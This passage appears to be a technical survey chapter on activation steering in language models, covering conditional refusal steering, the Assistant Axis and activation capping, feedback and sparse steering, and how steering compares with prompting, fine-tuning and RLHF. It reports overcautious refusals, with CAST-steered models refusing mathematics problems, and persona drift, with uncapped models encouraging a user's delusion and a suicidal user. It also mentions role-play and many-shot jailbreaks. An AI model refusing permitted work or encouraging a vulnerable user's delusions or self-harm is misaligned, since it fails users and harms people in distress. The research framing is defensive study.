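Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. Suppose c = (1,0), the threshold θ is 0.3, and α = 0.5. The activation (1,3) has a similarity of 0.32, so the software adds v and gets (2, 3.5). The activation (0,3) has a similarity of 0 and is unchanged. In practice, the software checks the condition at one layer and adds v at others. Once a prompt meets the condition, the software adds v at every later step of generation.

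Lee, Padhi and colleagues computed c by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then used an automated search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below that threshold. With the chosen settings, they steered Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. They tested the result on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions.

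| Model | Refused, harmful: before → after | Refused, harmless: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Developers can also combine conditions, for example by adding the refusal vector if a prompt resembles either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison can make the model refuse everything except health questions. The method worked better for topics clearly distinct from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

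A threshold that separates harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions may not work for other harmless prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, applied CAST to models answering two sets of mathematics problems, and the models' accuracy fell to 0%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations for these problems were mostly on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused. The low refusal rates in the table may therefore not hold for requests unlike those in Alpaca, and a developer would have to test the condition on every kind of request the model is likely to receive.

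### The Assistant Axis

Setting a minimum on the projection is also a conditional edit, but the same vector is used both to check whether an edit is needed and to make it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used such a minimum in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to keep chat models in their usual character. Post-training teaches a model to write as a helpful assistant, but the model can still take on many other characters. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether a direction in activation space measures how far a model has moved from the assistant.

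The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with help from another language model. Each role had five system prompts and answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations over the suitable responses to get a vector for each role.

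Principal component analysis of these vectors gave a similar main direction in all three models. At one end were roles such as evaluator and consultant, and at the other were characters such as bards and ghosts. The model's default activation lay very close to the consultant end. Because the main direction might be something else in another model, Lu and colleagues recommend computing the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

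v = (mean default activation) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to adopt other identities. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered without steering that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. With steering, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers less common on a set of 1,100 prompts, each of which combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. These jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering, depending on the model.

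The direction partly predates assistant training. When Lu and colleagues added it to models that had not been post-trained, the models' text shifted towards helpful human roles such as therapists and consultants.

#### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues next measured the projection over conversations of up to 15 turns, using other language models to play the users. For each combination of model and simulated user, they ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. Projections stayed close to the assistant's usual range in coding and writing help, but fell much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

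The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on a gradual build-up, despite what the word "drift" suggests. A statistical model given only the text of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved since the previous turn. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

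A low projection made harmful behaviour more likely but did not determine it. Lu and colleagues had each model play a role in one turn, then asked it a harmful question in the next. The correlation between the first turn's projection and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. For example, angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

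The assistant's usual manner may be less stable during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at points along a coding session of 9,643 agent steps and found that some drifted substantially. A one-off intervention, called an anchor, largely restored the usual manner.

#### Activation capping

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum on the projection using the one-sided formula above, which they call activation capping. To get a useful effect, they had to apply it to several adjacent layers at once, each with its own axis and minimum. They compared minimums at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in their role-playing and default responses. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

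Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the success rates without steering, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work after that reduction. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so capping could perform somewhat worse on new prompts. They report these results for Qwen and Llama but not for Gemma.

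They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model was more cautious and did not encourage the delusion. In another, uncapped Llama encouraged a user who was expressing suicidal thoughts, while capped Llama recognised signs of serious distress. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replays do not show how a person would have responded to the capped model.

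All three models in the study were open-weight, none was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, and the calibration was in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969.

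The English axis still worked fairly well as a steering vector in other languages. Yoo and colleagues tested plain addition on a jailbreak in nine languages, where strong steering towards the assistant cut clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. The English axis and each language's own axis gave similar results when steering strongly in that direction. When they steered away from the assistant, the language's own axis increased harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one.

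The English minimum is a bigger problem because the average default activation was below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would change even ordinary conversations in those languages. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how those changes would affect the answers, and nobody checked their machine translations. A developer would still need to set the minimum separately for each language.

### Feedback between layers

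When software edits several layers, each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. A vector computed from the unedited model can then be too large, too small or slightly off in direction. One remedy is to compute the vectors in order, with the earlier edits already in place. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* adds a standard method from engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. At layer k, it first measures r(k), the remaining difference between the average desired activation and the average edited one. The steering vector is then

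u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The first term corrects the current difference. The second adds up earlier differences, so a difference that persists from layer to layer gets a larger correction. The third reduces the correction when the difference is shrinking quickly, to avoid overshooting. If the difference along a single direction is 4, 2 and 1 at successive layers, with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55.

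Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tested PID steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. A classifier labelled 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's outputs as toxic without steering, 1.20% with plain addition using CAA, and 0.51% with PID steering. For Llama3-8B the figures were 5.80%, 1.82% and 0.72%. PID steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama, similar to the losses with CAA.

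Much of the improvement came from computing the vectors in order, which brought toxicity down to 0.68% for Gemma and 1.21% for Llama even without the two extra terms. But this doesn't always help. In the TopoSteer experiments, recomputing the vectors after each edit gave the standard version slightly worse results in eight of ten comparisons.

The developer uses this feedback only to compute the vectors, which then stay fixed during generation. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the same kind of controller during generation, in models that control robots. The controller measures the error in the robot's behaviour at each time step and adjusts the steering strength in response.

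### Editing fewer numbers

Adding a vector usually changes every number in an activation, including those that don't help with the task. AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead edits at most 100 numbers in the whole model. For each position in an activation, it counts how often the value is higher in the positive example of a pair than in the negative one, and how often it is lower. It then edits the positions with the most consistent differences.

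In the three example pairs, the differences are (1,0), (4,−1) and (1,4). The first number is higher in the positive text every time, so it scores 1. The second is higher once, lower once and unchanged once, so it scores 1/3. AUSteer would therefore edit the first number and leave the second alone. It also multiplies the current value instead of adding a constant:

x′ = x + γx

The size of γ is the overall strength multiplied by the position's score, and γ is negative if the value at that position is usually lower in the positive texts. With an overall strength of 0.5, (1, 3) becomes (1.5, 3).

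The tests covered commonsense questions and mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, using the better of two versions of AUSteer for each model.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | AUSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 56.01% | 58.47% | 61.34% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.21% | 81.11% | 83.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64% | 80.63% | 83.21% |

AUSteer's advantage over CAA was between 2.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Multiplication seems to matter at least as much as "steering less", which is Feng and colleagues' explanation. When they selected positions in Gemma the same way but added fixed amounts instead of multiplying, accuracy was 82.05%, only 0.94 points above CAA. Multiplying by the current value added the other 1.91 points. The comparison isn't exact because CAA edits the residual stream and this version of AUSteer edits values inside the multilayer perceptrons. The choice of positions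 still matters, since editing randomly chosen ones gave only 79.08%.

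## How steering compares with prompting inside the model

Prompts and steering vectors both change a model's activations. The developer chooses the change a steering vector makes and usually applies the same one at every token, whereas the model's own weights determine the change a prompt makes, which can differ from token to token.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose one formula for prompting and steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026, first released November 2025). If a prompt contains several questions with narcissistic answers, the model's next answer is more likely to be narcissistic too. They treat this as Bayesian inference about a latent concept, "answer as a narcissist". The concept has a prior probability before the model processes any examples. Each example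 is evidence that raises the concept's probability, while steering shifts the prior.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies the prior odds, so on a logarithmic scale the two add up. With N examples in the prompt and a steering strength of α, the formula is

log-odds of the concept = b + aα + γN^ρ

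Here b is the log of the prior odds without steering, a sets how much the steering counts, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones, as researchers had found with long prompts. The steering term doesn't depend on the prompt, as in the simplified last-layer model.

As a simple case, suppose the log prior odds are −4 and each example adds 1. The table compares an unsteered model with one in which steering adds 2.

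| Examples | Unsteered log-odds | Unsteered probability | Steered log-odds | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 3 | 95.3% |

The unsteered model reaches even odds after four examples and the steered model after two. In general, the crossover comes at

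N* = [−(b + aα)/γ]^(1/ρ)

If each additional example has less effect than the one before, steering reduces the number of examples needed by more. With ρ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, steering moves the crossover from 16 examples to four.

The formula also predicts sudden transitions. In the unsteered column, the first example adds about 3 percentage points and the fourth adds 23. The effect of steering also depends on the number of examples. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 10 points with no examples and by 46 points with three. A vector that seems weak in tests with short prompts could therefore have a large effect late in a conversation that has already made the concept more likely. Bigelow and colleagues suggest using the formula to predict when many-shot jailbreaking will succeed. The attack fills a long prompt with examples of the behaviour that safety training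 is meant to prevent.

They tested the formula on five personas, which were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, and "yes" matched the persona in half of them. They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with CAA vectors at a range of strengths, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then fitted the four constants to the average results and predicted the results at strengths they had left out of the fit.

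The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations for the probabilities were 0.97 or 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

These results are good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, at least for yes-or-no questions and difference-in-means vectors. They are weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because a fixed instruction at the top of the prompt could also add a constant to the log-odds, and the formula would fit just as well. Most of the steering strengths held out for testing also lay between strengths used in the fitting, so the test mainly covered interpolation.

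The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond a strength of about 3 for the first three personas and 1.5 for the other two, the answers drifted towards 50–50, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. In an exploratory test, Bigelow and colleagues scaled vectors to the same length and found that those computed from questions that followed earlier examples steered less well than those from single questions. They found this counterintuitive and can't yet explain it.

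### The tokens a prompt changes

The Bayesian formula predicts answers without describing the activations that produce them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured those activations directly. They had a model write a response with an instruction in its prompt, such as one to flatter the user. They then ran the same response through the model without the instruction and subtracted the two activations at each token i:

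Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Adding Δᵢ back to the second set of activations gives exactly the first set. In this sense a prompt is a kind of activation steering, with a separate vector for every token. Prompting would be the same as adding a constant αv only if all these vectors had the same direction and length.

The lengths varied a great deal. An instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' activations strongly and others barely. The largest changes came at sentence markers and branching points, where the response could become more or less sycophantic. The pattern was similar for other traits and models. Setting a minimum on the projection, as activation capping does, would not reproduce this pattern, because it makes the largest edits where the projection is lowest.

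Heyman and Vandeputte's alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), calculates a strength for each token from the token's own activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + c)

Training sets the vector v, the direction w and the offset c. For example, suppose v = (2,1) and α = 0.5 as before, with w = (0.5, 0) and c = −0.5. For the activation (1,3), λ is 0, so the activation doesn't change. For (3,2), λ is 1, and the activation becomes (4, 2.5).

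To train PSR for a trait, the researchers generated 1,000 responses to prompts that asked for it, then discarded any that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. One version minimises the squared difference between the PSR activations and those produced by the prompt. Another maximises the probability of the example response without requiring the activations to match. Both can edit a single layer, or all layers with separate values of v, w and c for each.

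The table shows how strongly the models expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on average. The researchers set the strength of each steering method so that its responses were about as coherent as the prompted ones. All the trained methods in the table used the squared-difference objective.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
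| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token clearly helped when steering edited only one layer. Editing every layer helped more, and constant vectors then scored about as well as PSR. Measurements of internal activations may explain why. Constant steering at one layer initially made the activations less like the prompted ones than they were without steering. By the later layers, the changes had begun to concentrate on the same tokens as with a prompt, so the rest of the network seems to turn a constant edit into something more like a prompt's effect.

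In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, all-layer PSR matched the activations from the sycophancy prompt it imitated more closely than differently worded sycophancy prompts did. This suggests that one direction per layer, with a strength that varies by token, can capture most of the effect of such an instruction.

On *AxBench*, all-layer PSR scored 0.871 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 with Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075, and DiffMean scored 0.178 and 0.322. PSR's gain over prompting on the smaller model came with answers that were noticeably less relevant to the question.

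Format instructions were harder. The table compares prompting with the all-layer version of PSR trained on response probabilities. It covers 12 types of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

| Instructions followed | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompting | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

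Five of the 12 instruction types include a detail that changes from request to request, such as how many sections to write. PSR learns one vector per type, so it cannot specify the number. With those five types excluded, PSR beat prompting in three of the four models. For several types, though, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, so those instructions probably need more than one direction.

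### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt is complete before the response begins, whereas most steering methods keep editing the model's activations at every token it generates. *One Token Can Be Enough*, released in October 2026, examines whether steering could also stop early. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) had already trained vectors to edit activations only at the prompt's tokens. Prefix Steering instead adds an ordinary vector at one to five positions, starting with the last token of the prompt.

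The idea rests on how attention combines information. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every available token a weight, and its output is the weighted average of numbers called values, which it computes from the tokens' activations. Suppose that the last token of the user's question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and that the tokens before it have a combined weight of 2 and an average value of 1. The output is (2 + 2)/3, or about 1.33. Now add an instruction token with a weight of 1 and a value of 6:

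(2×1 + 1×2 + 1×6) / 4 = 2.5

Steering can produce the same output without the extra token. It has to change the last token's activation so that its weight becomes 2 and its value becomes 4, the average of 2 and 6:

(2×1 + 2×4) / 4 = 2.5

*One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, under mild conditions, some steering vector always reproduces an instruction's effect on the output of one attention head. The right vector depends on the instruction, the context and the token whose attention output is being matched. The same vector keeps working for some later tokens, and for others the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of tokens where it works. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, errors tended to grow as the prompt got longer or as steering covered more positions. The proof holds other activations fixed, so it doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent across a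 whole model or a whole response.

Steering at one position can replace steering at several if the strength is multiplied by the total attention weight on all of them and divided by the weight on the one that remains. For example, steering four equally weighted positions at a strength of 0.1 would become steering one position at 0.4. Of the strengths tested, the one calculated this way gave the closest match in attention, but it may not be the best strength for changing behaviour.

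The behavioural tests used four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, controlling sentiment and controlling politeness. The other two asked for the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to accuracy on general questions and mathematics, but steering throughout gave stronger control in some cases.

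Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering worked better for safety and plain-text answers. The results for the two answer formats probably differ because models already tend to box mathematical answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to counteract that tendency.

The formatting tasks are also a good test of how long the effect lasts, because the final answer comes after all the reasoning. Researchers don't yet know how a one-token edit can affect text so much later. The edit may change the stored results for the steered token, which later tokens can still use, or it may only change the first few words, which then influence the rest. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" immediately after the steered token and went on to refuse, which would fit either explanation.

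### Can steering do what words cannot?

Turner and colleagues suspected in 2023 that steering could produce behaviour that no prompt would, such as eloquent mathematics. Others have since made similar claims, but they confuse whether a prompt could produce the same activations as steering with whether it could produce the same behaviour.

A prompt almost certainly cannot reproduce the activations that steering produces. A model with a limited context length can process only a finite number of prompts. Each prompt gives one activation at a particular layer and position, so together they give a finite set of points in a continuous space. A steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points to match a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the probability of this is zero under assumptions that fit most trained transformers.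 The result holds even for difference-in-means vectors, which are computed from the model's own activations. If someone designs a vector to hit one of the points, the activations separate again at the next token.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the argument applies equally to a vector too small to change a single word of the response. In practice, a prompt only needs to come close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. In their experiments, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, prompts with many examples eventually produced behaviour similar to steering, even though their activations moved further away from the steered ones.

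Mishra and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the Bayesian account. It is evidence against the idea that examples and steering work through the same internal states, but Bigelow and colleagues tested predictions about answers. Two different sets of activations can give the same probability of "yes", so both findings can be correct.

A prompt can produce almost any single response by including the text and asking the model to repeat it, so a more useful test of the claim about behaviour is whether words can describe a way of responding that carries over to new questions. The closest evidence comes from work on trained words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argued that people need new words to communicate with models about some concepts, and proposed adding a made-up word to the vocabulary. Training adjusts only the vector that represents this word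 at the input. This vector can take values no ordinary word has, but it enters through the prompt rather than at a middle layer.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They asked the model to describe each word, had a stronger model condense its replies into an English instruction, and tested that instruction in place of the word. They scored both the word and the instruction by how much each closed the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

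| Behaviour | Trained word | English description |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

Ordinary English recovered most of the effect and sometimes exceeded it. The largest shortfall was on the word "like", even though that behaviour is easy to describe as "use the word 'like' very often". Hewitt and colleagues suggest the stronger model may have picked up on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, rather than on any description Gemma gave of the behaviour.

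Their best candidate for something words can't express is a concept they call "likely". An answer is "likely" if another model, Gemini, assigns it a higher probability than a reference answer. The trained word produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for a prompt with five examples. But a prompt with five examples of answers that were both short and likely reached 60.5%. Most of the gap therefore came from the choice of examples, and a better prompt might have closed the rest.

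Failing to find a suitable prompt is also weak evidence that none exists, because some effective prompts are phrases nobody would think to try. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had been trained to associate with single-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been trained on the word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

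There is strong evidence that steering can produce activations that prompts cannot, but little evidence yet that this leads to kinds of behaviour beyond the reach of prompting. Steering may still be easier than finding a prompt that works, as with the plain-text answers.

There is clearer evidence that steering does worse than prompting on some tasks. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting, but for imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The proposed explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but struggles to supply knowledge or a detailed identity that isn't already active in the context. A person's name in the prompt may be enough to activate what the model learned about them, and different facts can then matter at different points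 in the answer, whereas a constant vector adds the same numbers at every token.

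## How steering compares with fine-tuning and RLHF

Fine-tuning and RLHF change a model's weights, and simple algebra shows that some weight changes have exactly the same effect as a steering vector.

### Steering vectors as weight changes

Much of a transformer consists of linear steps. Each one multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and may add a bias c:

output = Wx + c

Adding αv to this output gives

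Wx + c + αv = Wx + (c + αv)

Adding a steering vector v with strength α to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias from c to c + αv. If that output goes straight into the residual stream, a developer can make the steering permanent by editing the bias, or by adding one if the model has none. The two are equivalent only if steering applies to every token at the same strength, so a fixed bias cannot reproduce steering that skips the prompt or changes between requests.

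Fine-tuning usually changes W as well. The simplest such change is a rank-1 update, which LoRA trains at its smallest setting. It uses two vectors, a and b, and adds the following to the output:

b(a · x)

The added vector always lies along b, but its size depends on the input. The table uses a = (1,0), b = (2,1) and a steering vector of (2,1).

| Input | Constant steering adds | Rank-1 update adds |
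|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,1) |
| (3,2) | (2,1) | (6,3) |
| (0,2) | (2,1) | (0,0) |

LoRA of rank 8 adds eight such terms, each with its own direction, so it can also move different inputs in different directions.

Some steering methods are closer to a rank-1 update than to a bias. Removing a direction v̂ subtracts (h · v̂)v̂ from the activation h, which is a rank-1 update with a = v̂ and b = −v̂. A developer can build this into the weights exactly by removing v̂ from everything that writes to the residual stream. Prompt Steering Replacement would be a rank-1 update plus a bias if its strength were not clipped at zero. Conditional steering and activation capping depend on thresholds, so a change to one weight matrix can't reproduce them.

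### How far the equivalence extends

A layer also contains non-linear steps, and for these the match is only approximate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out the relationship for small changes to a multilayer perceptron. In its simplest form, the perceptron computes

y = W₂ φ(W₁h)

Here φ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. A small change Δh to the activation changes y by approximately

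W₂ D W₁ Δh

where D holds the slopes of φ at its current inputs. Small changes to the two weight matrices change y by approximately

W₂ D (ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂) φ(W₁h)

Steering reproduces the first term if W₁Δh = (ΔW₁)h. Suppose W₁ and h are single numbers, and fine-tuning raises W₁ from 2 to 2.1. When h is 3, fine-tuning raises W₁h from 6 to 6.3, and adding 0.15 to h while leaving W₁ at 2 does the same. When h is 1, the matching shift is only 0.05. The shift therefore depends on the activation, as it did with the rank-1 update.

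The second term is harder to match by steering the perceptron's input, because a new W₂ can produce outputs that the old one could not. Steering the perceptron's output avoids this problem. Adila and colleagues instead steer at the end of the whole layer. In the Llama model they measured, the perceptron's output was 40% to 70% as large as the layer's output, so steering it alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes.

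At the end of a layer, some edit always matches fine-tuning exactly. As Heyman and Vandeputte did for prompts, a researcher can measure the difference in activations at each token and add it back. The practical question is how simple a rule can predict those differences. Adila and colleagues trained one at every layer:

h′ = h + B(Ah)

The matrix A reduces the activation to eight numbers, and B turns these back into a vector of the original length. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were each evaluated on six reasoning tests, and each model's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The method trained about 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

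That result is for a vector that depends on the input. With a single constant vector at each layer, which is much closer to ordinary steering, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points lower on average than with full fine-tuning. Both kinds of vector were also trained on the same examples as fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about vectors computed by difference-in-means.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when changes are large. Suppose φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and one neuron's input is −1. The slope there is zero, so the approximation predicts that changing the input will have no effect. But raising the input by 2 brings it to 1, which changes the neuron's output from 0 to 1. Strong steering or long fine-tuning can activate many neurons in this way at once.

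Apart from size, fine-tuning and steering also differ in which part of a layer's output they change. A layer computes F(x) and adds it to the existing activation x. Fine-tuning the layer changes F(x) but not x, while steering at the end of the layer changes their sum. For example, let x be a single number, and let F(x) be x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs 2 and −2 then give 4 and −2. Suppose the developer wants 4 and −4 instead. Rescaling F through fine-tuning can't change the second output, because F(−2) is zero. Doubling the sum through steering gives −4 but also turns the 4 into 8. The developer can get both outputs by combining the methods, using fine-tuning to set F to zero and steering to double the sum.

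Adila and colleagues therefore trained weights and activation edits together. The two tended to learn the same thing unless a constraint kept their directions apart. With that constraint, the combination had the best score in three of nine comparisons, tied for best in two and lost in four. Combining them has a real theoretical advantage, but it made little difference on these tests.

### Turning trained weights into a steering vector

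If a weight change resembles a shift in activations, a developer can also start with the weights and calculate the vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, published a method for this in October 2026. They multiply a trained LoRA update by a number s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. For each of many prompts, they calculate how quickly the activation changes as s rises from zero. The steering vector is the average:

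v = mean of dh/ds at s = 0

For the rank-1 update above, the inputs (1,2) and (3,2) give rates of (2,1) and (6,3), so v is their average, (4,2). This is twice the change that fine-tuning makes to the first input and two-thirds of the change it makes to the second. Averaging over prompts causes this error, and a second error can arise if the activation doesn't change in a straight line as s increases. Kunda and colleagues derive upper limits for both errors and combine LoRA updates in a way that keeps the errors small.

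The experiment used LoRA updates trained for three styles: explaining everything through an elaborate analogy, writing only in bullet points, and using archaic, sophisticated language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 example conversations for each style. Classifiers checked whether the models' answers showed the intended styles, alone and in combination. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | LoRA weights |
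|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

The one-layer vectors averaged 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best of the other steering methods and 79.9% for the weights. The weights had the advantage of acting at every layer, but applying the vectors at every layer helped substantially only in Qwen.

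The gap was largest for analogies, which one-layer vectors produced 19.8% of the time and the weights 74.8%. For bullet points, the figures were 65.9% and 94.4%. The rank-1 example suggests why, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Bullet points require much the same change whatever the question, but an analogy has to fit its subject, and averaging over prompts discards whatever varies from one prompt to the next.

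The method needs a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't avoid training. Its benefit is that developers can add the resulting vectors together and adjust them for each request.

### What RLHF optimises

Lambert gives the standard objective of RLHF, which in simplified notation is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score that the reward model r gives to the model's responses y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the new model's responses. A large β keeps the model close to the original, while a small β lets it move further away to get a higher reward.

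This objective has a known solution, which is also the starting point for DPO:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two responses, so ideal RLHF training multiplies the odds of response y against response z by

exp([r(x, y) − r(x, z)]/β)

In the simplified last-layer model, steering multiplies the odds of token y against token z by exp(α v · (u(y) − u(z))). The RLHF factor has the same form, with 1/β in place of α, but it depends on the prompt and the whole response. The steering factor is the same for every prompt and applies to one token at a time.

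Suppose one user asks a model to confirm that 7 × 8 is 54, and another asks it to confirm that 7 × 8 is 56. The original model agrees with the first user 80% of the time and with the second 95% of the time. A steering vector against agreement divides the odds of agreeing by 20 in both cases. A good reward model gives higher scores for correcting the first user and agreeing with the second, so RLHF can divide the odds of agreeing by 20 for the first user and multiply them by 20 for the second.

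| User's claim | Agrees: original | Agrees: steering | Agrees: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 54 | 80% | 17% | 17% |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | 95% | 49% | 99.7% |

Steering is often more flexible than this example suggests. Later layers can respond to the same vector differently depending on context, and a developer can restrict steering to prompts that meet a condition. Better contrasting texts might also separate deference to the user from agreement in general. Even so, the reward model's score for each case provides information that a constant vector doesn't contain.

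The reward in RLHF also determines how the model trades one aim against another. If people prefer replies that are both candid and tactful to replies that are only candid, the reward model can learn to score the tactful ones higher. A contrast vector for candour gives a direction, but it doesn't show at what point more candour makes replies too tactless. The developer has to decide that by setting the steering strength α, usually to one value for all prompts.

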